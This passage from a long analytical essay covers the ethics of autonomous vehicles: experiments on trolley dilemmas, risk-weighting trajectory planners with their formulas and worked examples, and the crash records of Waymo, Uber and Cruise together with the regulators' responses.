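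That makes a strong link unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a modest one. The published test result implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.7 to 2.7 around the 1.35, and this range includes 2.14. The students' doubts about the shocks also made the experiment less like a real dilemma, although most of them felt very uncomfortable and leaving out the complete sceptics didn't change the results. When the experimenters asked afterwards how sure the students had been that no shocks would follow, the average answer was 55 per cent.

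The later version used people and real shocks. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* reports two experiments by Bostyn and his colleagues, with 794 participants in total. Bostyn's article *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality* describes the setup. Three people sit with electrodes on their wrists, and two of them are about to get a painful but safe shock. The participant can let this happen, or can walk up to the third person, look them in the eye and press a button on their shoulder to redirect the shock to them. The three people were working with the experimenters, but the shocks did hurt them.

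This time the written answers from two weeks earlier predicted behaviour, though not well. The research paper describes the link as moderate, while Bostyn calls it "only very modest". The participant's closeness to the possible victims made no significant difference, and neither did the victims' gender. When Bigman and Gray made people choose between saving men and women, 87.7 per cent saved women. Their question was about deaths rather than shocks, but a preference that large should still have had some effect here.

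Participants then watched the shocks and faced the same choice again. About a third switched, mostly to share the pain more fairly. Bostyn says that people's first decisions did not help him predict their second. This is consistent with two thirds repeating their choice, because if about four in five people pick the more popular option in each round, about two thirds would repeat by chance alone.

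Participants in Bostyn's interviews often gave reasons that no survey had offered them. Some thought that two people in pain at least had each other. Others said that fate had decided who sat where and they didn't want to be responsible. These answers support a criticism made in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a December 2025 paper, that psychologists habitually label everyone who acts in such a dilemma a utilitarian and everyone who doesn't a follower of moral rules. A participant who does nothing because they don't want to be responsible isn't defending the principle that one must never harm the innocent, and an engineer would be wrong to count them as supporting it.

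Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, used money instead of pain. He tracked down 301 people who had answered ordinary trolley questions online four or five years earlier and showed them pictures of a trolley heading for bags of money. Each bag was another participant's one-dollar bonus, and pulling a lever would make the trolley destroy the bags on the side track instead. Participants faced fifteen combinations of none, one, three or five bags on each track, and one of their choices was carried out with real money.

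People who had minimised deaths years before were more likely to minimise lost bonuses now, and people who had stood by while more died than necessary were more likely to stand by again. The evidence for other kinds of choice was weaker. It is impressive that any link lasted so long. But when there were bags on both tracks, more than four people in five saved the greater number every time, which left little disagreement to predict. Losing a dollar is also far less serious than losing a life.

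These experiments suggest that hypothetical answers predict fairly well what most people will do when the choice is simply between more harm and less, but poorly what a particular person will do. The second limitation matters less for cars than it may seem, because a regulator needs to know what the public would support, not how one driver would behave. Regulators should worry more that participants changed their minds once they had seen who suffered last time. A fleet of cars will also have a history, and a rule that looks fair in a single crash may look less fair after many crashes in which cyclists were the ones hurt.

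### Ordinary traffic

Nearly all of this research concerns crashes in which somebody must die. Cecchini and colleagues studied everyday driving in two experiments published in September 2026. In one, 457 professional ethicists each rated, from 1 to 10, what the driver did in two short stories. The stories included a parent who meets a yellow light while hurrying to get a child to school, and a man taking a cat to the vet. The researchers varied whether the driver had a good or bad character, whether they obeyed the traffic rule, and whether there was a minor collision. Half the ethicists read the stories and half watched them as computer-generated video.

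| Difference in average rating | Read the story | Watched the video |
|---|---|---|
| Good character rather than bad | +1.06 | +3.72 |
| Obeyed the rule rather than broke it | −1.37 | +1.66 |
| No collision rather than a collision | +1.97 | +0.13 |

The driver's character affected the ratings most overall. Ethicists who read the story preferred drivers who broke the rule, while those who watched it preferred drivers who obeyed. A collision lowered readers' ratings but barely changed viewers' ratings. Cecchini and colleagues suggest that readers may have imagined circumstances that excused the rule-breaking, but they can't confirm this with their design.

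The ethicists' preferred moral theories made no detectable difference to their ratings. The researchers see this as a hopeful sign that designers could build cars around shared judgements, but that is too optimistic. If professional ethicists reverse their view of running a yellow light depending on whether they read about it or watch it, designers would need to know which judgement to use.

In the second experiment, 146 students watched fifteen clips each on a 360-degree screen, and the driver's character again strongly and consistently influenced their judgements. This is hard to apply to self-driving cars, since the bad driver in one story is an abusive parent and a car has no family. Cecchini and colleagues think people may infer something like character from how a car accelerates, brakes and gives way. That is plausible, but every driver in the yellow-light and vet stories was human,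 so nobody has yet shown that people judge software this way.

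## How driving software distributes risk

When a car accelerates, brakes or gives way, it shifts danger from one person to another. A car overtaking a cyclist can keep closer to the cyclist or to the oncoming traffic, and either choice makes somebody slightly less safe. Every ordinary manoeuvre affects both the probability of a collision and the harm it would do. Krügel and Uhl (2024) argue in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* that both sides of the debate about crash dilemmas have overlooked this. Ethicists treat the collision as certain and discuss only how bad it will be and for whom, while engineers work on making collisions less likely and doubt that the ethicists' question matters.

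### How small risks add up

In a 2019 article, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan argued that small choices in everyday driving, repeated many times, affect who dies. Suppose a fleet of self-driving cars overtakes cyclists a billion times a year, and each time has a 1 in 100 million chance of killing the cyclist and a 2 in 100 million chance of killing a passenger. On average, ten cyclists and twenty passengers die each year. An engineer then moves the cars slightly closer to the cyclists, which doubles the cyclists' risk and halves the passengers'. The fleet still kills an average of thirty people a year, but now twenty are cyclists and ten are passengers.

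No single overtaking in this story is a trolley case. An investigator examining one of the crashes would find no moment at which the car chose a victim, because the choice is visible only in the totals across many crashes. Bull bars, the rigid metal frames some drivers fit to the front of their vehicles, work in a similar way. They protect the vehicle and make pedestrians' injuries worse. European regulators restricted them because of that overall pattern, without having to decide what any particular driver should have done.

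So designers can't avoid distributing risk, but the stakes may be small. The fleet's figures are invented, and a real company might find that lane position hardly affects deaths, or that waiting behind the cyclist makes everybody safer.

### A planner that counts everybody's risk

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, wrote the distribution of risk directly into a planner. Their open-source software repeats four steps:

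1. It generates many possible paths from the car's current position and speed, and estimates the risk that each path poses to every road user it has detected.
2. It sorts the paths into four levels of validity. A path that exceeds a "maximum acceptable risk" drops to a lower level.
3. It takes the highest level that contains any paths and calculates a cost for each of them.
4. It picks the path with the lowest cost, follows it for one time step and starts again.

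This list has no entry for doing nothing. In *Autonomous Driving Ethics*, Geisslinger, Poszler, Betz and colleagues (2021) point out that a trolley has an initial setting, whereas a planner actively computes every path, including the one straight ahead. Designers who share Lawlor's preference for staying in lane would have to add a penalty for swerving.

The first moral choices come in the estimate of harm. It starts from the sudden change of speed that a collision would cause. For a road user of mass $m$ who collides with another of mass $M$, this is

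$$\Delta v = \frac{M}{m + M}\,u, \qquad u = \sqrt{s^2 + S^2 - 2sS\cos\alpha}$$

where $s$ and $S$ are their speeds, $\alpha$ is the angle between their directions of travel, and $u$ is the speed of one relative to the other. The fraction gives the lighter party the larger share of the change. If a 1,500 kg car and a cyclist weighing 100 kg with the bicycle collide at a relative speed of 8 metres per second, the cyclist's speed changes by 7.5 metres per second and the car's by 0.5.

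The planner then converts the change of speed into a harm $H$ between 0 and 1:

$$H = \big[\,1 + \exp(a - b\,\Delta v - k)\,\big]^{-1}$$

Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the constants $a$, $b$ and $k$ to American crash data, separately for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. The value of $k$ depends on where the impact falls. $H$ is in effect the probability of a serious injury or worse.

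The formula leaves out age and sex, and Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately avoid judging whether death is worse than a lifelong disability. But their scale isn't neutral about severity, because the curve flattens as $H$ approaches 1. Once a serious injury is almost certain, a faster impact that turns the injury into a death adds very little to $H$. A planner that counted deaths separately would have more reason to keep braking in the worst crashes.

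The planner calculates the risk to each person at each moment along a path by multiplying the harm of a collision by its probability, and uses the highest value for each person. It then compares these values with a maximum acceptable risk, which has to be above zero for the car to move at all. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed this limit, for example, the car has to stay behind, because a safer path is available.

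When at least one path is fully valid, the planner adds penalties for delay and discomfort to its penalty for risk. When no path is fully valid, it considers only risk. The planner therefore trades a passenger's time against other people's safety on ordinary streets, but not in emergencies. A related proposal, *Ethical Decision-Making for Self-Driving Vehicles*, calls comfort and mobility subordinate to safety. An engineer still has to decide how much extra risk to a cyclist is acceptable to save a passenger ten seconds. Geisslinger and colleagues leave that tradeoff and the maximum acceptable risk for society to settle.

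### The four principles and their weights

The cost of risk combines four principles:

$$J_{\text{Risk}} = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - w_B J_R$$

Each $w$ is a weight that designers choose. For $n$ road users, where person $i$ has risk $R_i$ and would suffer harm $H_i$ in a collision, the terms are:

- **Overall risk**, $J_B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i R_i$, is the average risk. Minimising it is harm minimisation with probabilities included.
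- **Equality**, $J_E = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}|R_i - R_j|$, is the average gap between two people's risks.
- **Maximin**, $J_M = (\max_i H_i)^{\gamma}$, is the worst harm that anybody could suffer, however unlikely. The exponent $\gamma$, which is at least 1, is meant to reduce its influence.
- **Responsibility**, $J_R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i r_iR_i$, is a discount on the risk of people who helped to create the danger. The number $r_i$ runs from 0 for no responsibility up to, but not including, 1.

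The preprint appears to contain two errors. It repeats $J_B$ as the last term of the risk cost, which would cancel the first term, but the accompanying explanation shows that the last term should be $J_R$. It also omits the division by $n$ from $J_R$. Without that division, in a scene with four road users, the overall-risk and responsibility terms together would reward the planner for increasing the risk to anyone whose $r_i$ was above 0.25, which Geisslinger and colleagues say their design prevents.

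The planner assigns responsibility to road users on three grounds. The first is breaking a traffic rule. The planner calculates the area each person could legally and physically reach, and a collision outside that area adds to their responsibility. The second is driving a heavy vehicle, which adds a small share of responsibility however well the person drives. The third is having had room to avoid the crash, so a driver who runs into the car in front is responsible.

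Lawlor kept blame out of his rule because a car can't detect it. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Someone who runs into the road, for example, may be fleeing an attacker. They include responsibility anyway, partly to discourage people from stepping in front of self-driving cars knowing the cars will stop.

### A worked example

Suppose a car with one occupant can pass a cyclist on either of two paths. Path A runs close to the cyclist, while path B leaves the cyclist more room but brings the car nearer to a wall.

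| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Occupant's risk (probability × harm) | 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.004 | 0.10 × 0.3 = 0.030 |
| Cyclist's risk (probability × harm) | 0.04 × 0.9 = 0.036 | 0.005 × 0.9 = 0.0045 |
| Average risk, $J_B$ | 0.020 | 0.017 |
| Gap between risks, $J_E$ | 0.032 | 0.026 |
| Worst harm, with $\gamma = 1$ | 0.9 | 0.9 |

A selfish planner minimises only the occupant's risk, so it takes path A. Path B has the lower average risk and spreads risk more equally. Maximin scores both paths the same because the cyclist would suffer a harm of 0.9 in either collision, and the term doesn't include probability, even though one collision is eight times as likely as the other. With equal weights and nobody at fault, the car takes path B.

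If the cyclist has broken a traffic rule, the car's choice depends on $r$. The car still takes path B when $r$ is 0.5 but switches to path A once $r$ passes about 0.59. Without the equality term, it would switch at about 0.17. Geisslinger and colleagues don't say how much responsibility running a red light should carry, so their method doesn't yet determine whether the cyclist bears an eightfold risk.

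Suppose the car could also pass the cyclist more slowly but much closer, with a 0.10 chance of a collision and a harm of 0.8, while the occupant's risk stays as it is on path A. With equal weights and $\gamma = 1$, the planner selects this path even though the cyclist's risk is now 0.08, nearly eighteen times what it is on path B, because a small fall in the worst possible harm outweighs everything else. The exponent would have to be about 24 before the planner selected path B.

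The equality term can make somebody worse off for no one's benefit, a problem philosophers call levelling down. If both people have a risk of 0.030, the average is 0.030 and the gap is zero, for a total of 0.030. Cutting the occupant's risk to 0.020 without affecting the cyclist lowers the average to 0.025 but creates a gap of 0.010, so the total rises to 0.035. The planner would therefore reject the safer path.

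Dividing by the number of road users keeps the terms in the same range on busy and empty streets, as Geisslinger and colleagues intended, but it also reduces the weight of one person's risk when there are safe bystanders nearby. Suppose only the cyclist is in danger, and eight more people then appear on the pavement, none of them at risk. The cyclist's contribution to both the average and the equality term falls to a fifth of what it was, while the penalty for delay stays the same. The car may now overtake when it would have waited if the pavement had been empty.

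Careful tuning could avoid some of these results. But they show that four attractive principles aren't enough to make an attractive planner, and that a programmer can make a large moral decision by choosing an exponent.

According to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026), Kirchmair and Paulo objected in 2023 that the algorithm takes some ethical principles out of context and that the principles can directly oppose each other. The conflict alone is a weak objection, since people use weighted sums to balance conflicting aims. Taking principles out of context is more serious. Rawls proposed maximin for the basic rules of a society, and Leben's version for cars at least compares people's chances of survival. A maximin term that ignores the probability of a collision loses most of what made either idea appealing.

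### What the simulation found

Geisslinger and colleagues tested their planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios set in cities, in the countryside and on highways in the United States, Europe and China. Some scenarios came from recorded traffic, and the researchers designed others to be dangerous. They compared the ethical planner with a selfish one, which minimises only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignores risk. According to the project's instructions on Ecosyste.ms, each version has its own file of weights, so loading a different file can make the same program selfish or ethical.

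Most risks were close to zero with all three planners, so the researchers looked at the hundred highest for each group. Both planners that considered risk made everybody safer than the standard planner did. The ethical planner exposed pedestrians and cyclists to much less risk than the selfish one, and the car's occupants to slightly more. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced more risk than the occupants, since a collision hurts them more.

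These results are weaker than they look, because the researchers scored the planner with the same model that estimated the risks it was minimising. The crashes in the simulation are a slightly more independent test. They broadly matched the risk estimates, but the ethical and selfish planners caused similar amounts of harm to other road users as a whole, and there were few crashes.

The other road users in the simulation followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car, so the researchers left the responsibility principle out of the test. The only uncertainty they modelled was in predicting where other road users would go. According to a press release on Presseportal, road tests with a research vehicle called EDGAR were to follow.

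### Risk from the other driver's seat

When a self-driving car overtakes a lorry through its blind spot and pulls in ahead, the car's software may correctly calculate that there is enough room. The lorry driver doesn't know the car is there, so the manoeuvre is much riskier from their point of view. Tolksdorf and colleagues argue that planning software has not accounted for this difference. They distinguish the car's estimate of collision risk from the risk as it would appear to each other road user, given what that person can see and how badly the collision would hurt them.

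They say Geisslinger's planner accounts for neither difference. This criticism is unfair about injuries, because the planner's formula calculates a much larger change of speed for a cyclist than for the car that hits them. But the planner does leave out what other people can see.

Tolksdorf and colleagues built a planner with three settings. The egoistic setting minimises risk from the car's point of view, the altruistic setting minimises it from everybody else's, and the collective setting minimises the average of the two. They ran the planner in 683 scenarios: 547 at T-junctions, 71 in merging traffic and 65 from recordings of a Californian highway.

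The collective setting increased the car's own risk by 7 to 9 per cent compared with the egoistic setting, and cut the risk to each other road user by 8 to 22 per cent. These are percentages of different amounts, so they can't be subtracted from each other, but the collective setting never produced a higher combined risk than the egoistic one. The altruistic setting did worst overall. It put the car in considerably more danger without reliably making other people much safer than the collective setting did.

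The car made almost as much progress when it considered others. At the T-junctions, it travelled an average of 51.7 to 52.0 metres with the collective setting and 52.3 with the egoistic one. In one scenario, the collective car waited for another vehicle to pass before turning, while the egoistic car turned first. In a merging scenario, the collective car accelerated into a narrow gap when other drivers could easily predict what it would do, and waited for a larger gap when they couldn't.

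This is the most encouraging result in this line of work, because it suggests that a car can become much less selfish while giving up little. But nobody yet has a good model of what other drivers expect a car to do. Tolksdorf and colleagues set the uncertainty about those expectations by hand to low, moderate or high, and used the same level for everyone in a scene. Their simulated traffic also didn't react to the car. On a real road, a driver who sees a car yielding may pull out in front of it, which would change the risks for both.

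### Whether the car should simply brake

Davnall argues that braking is always the best response in an emergency, which would make this weighing unnecessary there. Tyres have limited grip to share between slowing the car and turning it, so a car that swerves has to brake less hard and hits whatever it hits at a higher speed. It is also more likely to skid, and a skidding car may strike something side-on, which is far more dangerous for the people inside. In figures that Davnall cites, a driver's risk of dying at an impact speed of 30 mph is 3 per cent in a frontal collision and 25 per cent when something strikes the driver's side.

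The cost of swerving is real but limited. Braking and turning forces act at right angles, so they share the grip according to

$$\sqrt{a_{\text{brake}}^2 + a_{\text{turn}}^2} \le a_{\max}$$

where $a_{\max}$ is the greatest acceleration the tyres can provide, about 8 metres per second squared on a good dry road. A car using 60 per cent of its grip to turn can still use 80 per cent to brake.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. If the car reacts instantly and brakes in a straight line, it hits the pedestrian at about 21 km/h. If it splits its grip in the way just described, it moves nearly two metres sideways in the same distance, enough to miss the pedestrian, but it is still travelling at roughly 30 km/h and would hit anyone standing in its new path considerably harder. This is a strong reason to brake in a straight line when the people in the two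 paths are alike, but it doesn't show that doing so is better when there are five people ahead and one to the side.

Davnall relies on the limits of a car's information to close that gap. Sensors at the height of a car may miss people standing behind other people. A car can't distinguish five sturdy adults from one frail one, and pedestrians may jump into the path of a swerve. A verge that looks empty may hide a ditch. Learning enough about everybody nearby to justify a swerve would require constant surveillance, which Davnall thinks would be wrong.

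This argument is convincing about pavements and verges, but less so about an adjacent lane. A car has to detect whether the next lane is empty before any ordinary lane change, so it will often have this information when an emergency begins. Davnall also limits the argument to crashes that involve a single vehicle. In Nyholm and Smids's truck case, braking does little to reduce the force of the collision. Davnall accepts that mounting a low kerb and then stopping might be safer. A car with a truck close behind it might do better to hit a loose tarpaulin than to brake fully. Given these exceptions, the Google engineer Andrew Chatham, whom Davnall quotes, seems right to say only that the answer is "almost always" to slam on the brakes.

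Even a car that always brakes in an emergency has already distributed risk through its approach speed and the distance it leaves when passing. Davnall accepts part of this and recommends lower speeds where lanes are narrow or bends are sharp, so that an emergency stop won't carry the car out of its lane. A rule for emergencies can't replace the weights that the planner uses during the rest of the journey.

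### Who sets the objective

Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, thinks that trolley cases draw attention away from this kind of design choice. She expects self-driving cars to use a mathematical model called a partially observable Markov decision process. The car never knows the exact state of the world, so it keeps a set of probabilities, called a belief, and updates it with each new observation. It then looks for a policy, meaning a rule that links beliefs to actions, with the highest expected total reward:

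$$\pi^* = \underset{\pi}{\arg\max}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\delta^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is a policy, $s_t$ is the state of the world at step $t$, $a_t$ is the car's action, and $r$ is the reward. The number $\delta$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count less, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all possible outcomes.

Unlike the bystander at the switch, this car makes a long series of decisions. An action that looks good now may lead to a bad outcome later, so the car can earn a higher total by slowing down well before a dilemma arises. Learning a good policy also takes many attempts. Roff mentions a drone that crashed more than 11,500 times while learning to navigate. To teach a car to handle trolley cases, engineers would have to put it through hundreds or thousands of them and tell it which outcomes were right. But people disagree about which outcomes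 are right, and they can't use the mathematics to decide.

The last point is correct, but it applies to every value in the reward, including the values Roff would rather discuss. Somebody has to decide how much a cyclist's safety matters relative to a passenger's time, and training won't settle that either. The need for thousands of crashes is a weaker objection, since engineers can simulate them.

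Roff is more persuasive about choices made outside the planner. She asks whether robot deliveries will reach poor districts without grocery shops, and whether cities will fence pedestrians off from the road to make it easier for the cars to navigate. A fence could affect the safety and freedom of everyone on a street, and no choice of weights in the software would make up for that. The effects of a fence are also hard to compare with those of a crash rule, and Roff doesn't try to measure the difference.

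### Commercial and learned systems

A company can publish a driving rule without publishing a set of weights. Examples include Google's 2016 order of priorities, which puts pedestrians and cyclists first, and the formal safety model that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driving-technology company Mobileye published in 2017. Geisslinger and colleagues describe the Mobileye model as guaranteeing that the car won't be responsible for an accident. Similarly, Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023) reports a Stanford researcher's view that applying the social contract that already governs human drivers to automated ones would be right and would essentially solve the trolley problem.

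Rules about fault are attractive because courts and insurers already use them. They can settle how a car should treat someone who is where they should be. But they give the planner little help in choosing between two legal, blameless ways of passing a cyclist, even though one may be much more dangerous than the other.

Many newer systems have no explicit rule for distributing risk. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* describes a planner in which a neural network generates possible paths and the system scores each one by how closely it resembles what a human driver would do. Companies such as Tesla and Wayve go further, training large networks that turn camera images more or less directly into driving.

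A planner that scores paths by how closely they resemble human driving has no separate weight for the cyclist's safety. If the drivers in its training data usually pass cyclists at one metre, it will tend to do the same, even if a metre and a half would delay the passenger by only a second. Engineers can change this by removing the close passes from the data, penalising them in training, or adding a check that rejects any path too near a cyclist. Each of these changes redistributes risk, just as changing $w_E$ would, although the engineer making it may see it as routine data cleaning.

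Regulators and other outsiders don't need to understand the network to measure how much room such a car leaves when it passes a cyclist, how fast it approaches a crossing, and whether either changes when there is a passenger on board.

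## What the crash records of self-driving cars show

Outsiders can already examine self-driving cars' crashes. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the United States, has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. A crash would resemble a trolley case if the car could not avoid hurting somebody but could affect who was hurt. Andrew Chatham said in 2016 that Google's cars had not yet faced such a choice. Google's project has since become Waymo, a robotaxi company, and no documented case seems to have emerged.

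Nobody seems to have published a count of dilemmas in a crash database. Martinho and colleagues came closest with a 2021 review of manufacturers' reports, cited in *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023). They found no mention of trolley problems, but the reports often discussed ethically difficult "edge cases", so companies may be describing similar situations in other words.

### Waymo's record

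By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo calculates that they had 82 per cent fewer crashes causing injury than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, and 95 per cent fewer causing serious injury or death. That works out at about 182 injury crashes instead of 1,023, and three serious ones instead of 58. The figures include injuries to anyone inside or outside the Waymo, whoever was at fault.

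| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Two vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Crash that follows from an earlier one | 55 | 23 |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 |

Rear-end collisions account for almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. Some may happen because the cars brake in response to hazards. The totals can't show how many, because Waymo doesn't publish who was at fault. Only 24 of the injury crashes involved pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, the people who appear most often in imagined dilemmas.

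### How fair the comparison is

Waymo calculates human crash rates from police records and mileage data for the counties where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles on streets other than freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It then raises the human injury crash rate, because NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without this adjustment, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. The adjustment is reasonable, since Waymo has to report every crash in which somebody claims an injury, but Waymo admits that a national estimate may not fit its cities.

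The average human driver is also a fairly low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Waymo has no comparable crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, but a study of insurance claims with the reinsurance company Swiss Re did compare Waymo with drivers of newer cars. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in general and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of recent models, so modern safety equipment explains little of the difference.

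Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that Waymo's cars drive only on city roads the company has mapped in advance. None of its main cities gets much snow. The cars also haven't driven far enough for a separate comparison of deaths. At the national rate of a little over one death per 100 million miles, only about three deaths would be expected if humans had driven the same distance.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund, independently compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The study covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The researchers removed duplicate reports and incidents that weren't real crashes, then judged from each description whether an ordinary driver would have called the police. On that basis, Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes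 than human drivers and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes, very close to Waymo's own figure. The results, based on only 64 driverless crashes in total, varied by city, from 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco and 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small.

IIHS mainly criticizes the reporting system. Companies must report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo publishes its driverless miles, so outsiders cannot calculate the other companies' crash rates. Waymo's good record is therefore evidence only about Waymo's own cars.

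### The death in Tempe

In the best-known fatal crash, in March 2018, an Uber test car with a human operator in the driving seat hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe at night. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated and found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away.

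The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it never predicted that she would walk into the car's path. The software's designers had not allowed for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk.

The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact but did nothing for a second, because Uber had added a delay to prevent needless emergency braking. Uber had also programmed the car not to brake hard if doing so could no longer prevent a collision. Uber relied on the operator to deal with such emergencies, and the operator had been looking at a phone. The car was still travelling at 39 miles per hour when it hit her.

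The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak safety procedures and poor supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. Perception, prediction, planning and oversight had all failed, but there was no choice between victims, since the NTSB described nobody else whom the car would have hit if it had braked. Uber's rule against hard braking was in effect a rule for unavoidable crashes. It was wrong under harm minimisation, maximin and Lawlor's rule about staying in lane, so deciding which of these to follow would not have helped Herzberg.

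### The pedestrian in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath it and dragged her about 20 feet.

An engineering review commissioned by Cruise found that the software had wrongly classified the impact as a collision with the side of the car. It was programmed to pull over after a side collision. It had also lost track of the woman, although her legs were still visible to one of the cameras. The reviewers thought an attentive human driver would have known that something had happened and would not have driven on without checking.

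The crash began rather like a trolley case, with a person suddenly landing in front of a moving car. But if the car had stayed still after the first impact, it would not have dragged her, and no one else would have been harmed in her place. It dragged her because its perception failed and it then made the wrong manoeuvre for the situation.

Cruise's first written report to NHTSA left out the dragging, and the company later paid fines for incomplete reporting. According to the California State Assembly, Cruise lost its permits to run a driverless service and to test cars without a human operator. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Omissions like this also affect counts of dilemmas, because crash databases depend heavily on what companies choose to report.

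### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica. She had minor injuries and walked to the kerb. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account based on video. The girl got out of the last of five cars queuing at a stop sign and ran across the road between that car and the SUV in front of it. The Waymo was coming the other way at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone. It had left a 15 mph zone about 40 feet earlier.

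Waymo's account, quoted in Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Robotaxi Strikes Child Near Santa Monica Elementary School* (2026), is that the car braked hard and had slowed to under 6 miles per hour when it touched her. If so, a slightly lower approach speed might have prevented the collision. Under steady braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount over the same distance. Here it fell by at least

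$$17^2 - 6^2 = 253,$$

so a car that began braking equally hard at the same distance from her would have stopped in time from any speed up to $\sqrt{253}$, or about 16 miles per hour. At 15, it would not have touched her. The calculation is rough, because a slower car would also have been somewhere else when she ran out.

Approach speed is also the main issue in the regulator's investigation. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the notice that opened it, the agency wants to know whether the car was cautious enough given how close it was to a school during drop-off. The notice describes the girl running from behind a double-parked SUV, while the NTSB describes a queue of cars. The difference matters because a queue outside a school at 8:30 a.m. is a sign that children may be about to get out.

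The NTSB has not yet determined the cause. If there was a failure, it was probably in planning, or in predicting that a child might appear. The Waymo had no passenger whose safety had to be weighed against the girl's. NHTSA mentions other children and a crossing guard nearby, but neither agency suggests that the car had to choose between her and any of them. The collision looks like Himmelreich's problem of how fast to approach a crosswalk.

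### Freeways, school buses and floods

Waymo's most serious problems in 2026 occurred on freeways, which its safety comparison excludes. In April, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones. On 18 May, seven in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo stopped its driverless freeway trips, updated the software of 3,871 cars and resumed the trips on 25 June.

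NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which contains Waymo's explanation, gives two possible reasons for the May incidents. The software either failed to recognise the construction zone or was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". The first would be a perception failure and the second a planning failure. The update made the software better at recognising construction zones and gave those zones a higher priority.

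It didn't solve the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. A Waymo also drove briefly onto the shoulder to get past police cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the repeated incursions "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused freeway trips everywhere, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026), whose headline wrongly attributes the nationwide pause to California. It was the second halt of the year, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

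Later in November, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars twice on the same day, once for entering closed freeway lanes and once for failing to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Waymo had fixed the second fault before it filed the notice, according to Rivers, but its only remedy so far for the first is to keep the cars off freeways. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn lane incidents.

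Of these cases, the planning fault in the recall report is the closest to a mistake about whose safety comes first. The report doesn't identify the "other freeway hazards". If they mainly threatened the car's passengers, the software was shifting danger from passengers to road workers. But protecting one group didn't require endangering the other, because the cars could have slowed down or stayed out of the closed lanes. People could also see that the ranking was wrong without solving the trolley problem.

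Two other recalls involved hazards that the cars had detected. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus but started moving again while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Both are planning failures, and in both situations the car could have waited.

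Waymo said it had finished installing the corrected software for the school bus recall on 17 November 2025. A year later, NHTSA began examining whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents reported to it had happened after that date, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, but children crossing in front of a school bus depend on every driver to wait.

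### What a crash report leaves out

The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a typical federal report, written by Waymo, about a crash in Miami Beach in July 2026. A Waymo slowed to a stop to give way to a pedestrian as another car pulled out. The other car began a U-turn and hit a cyclist, and the bicycle slid into the front of the stationary Waymo. The cyclist went to hospital with serious injuries.

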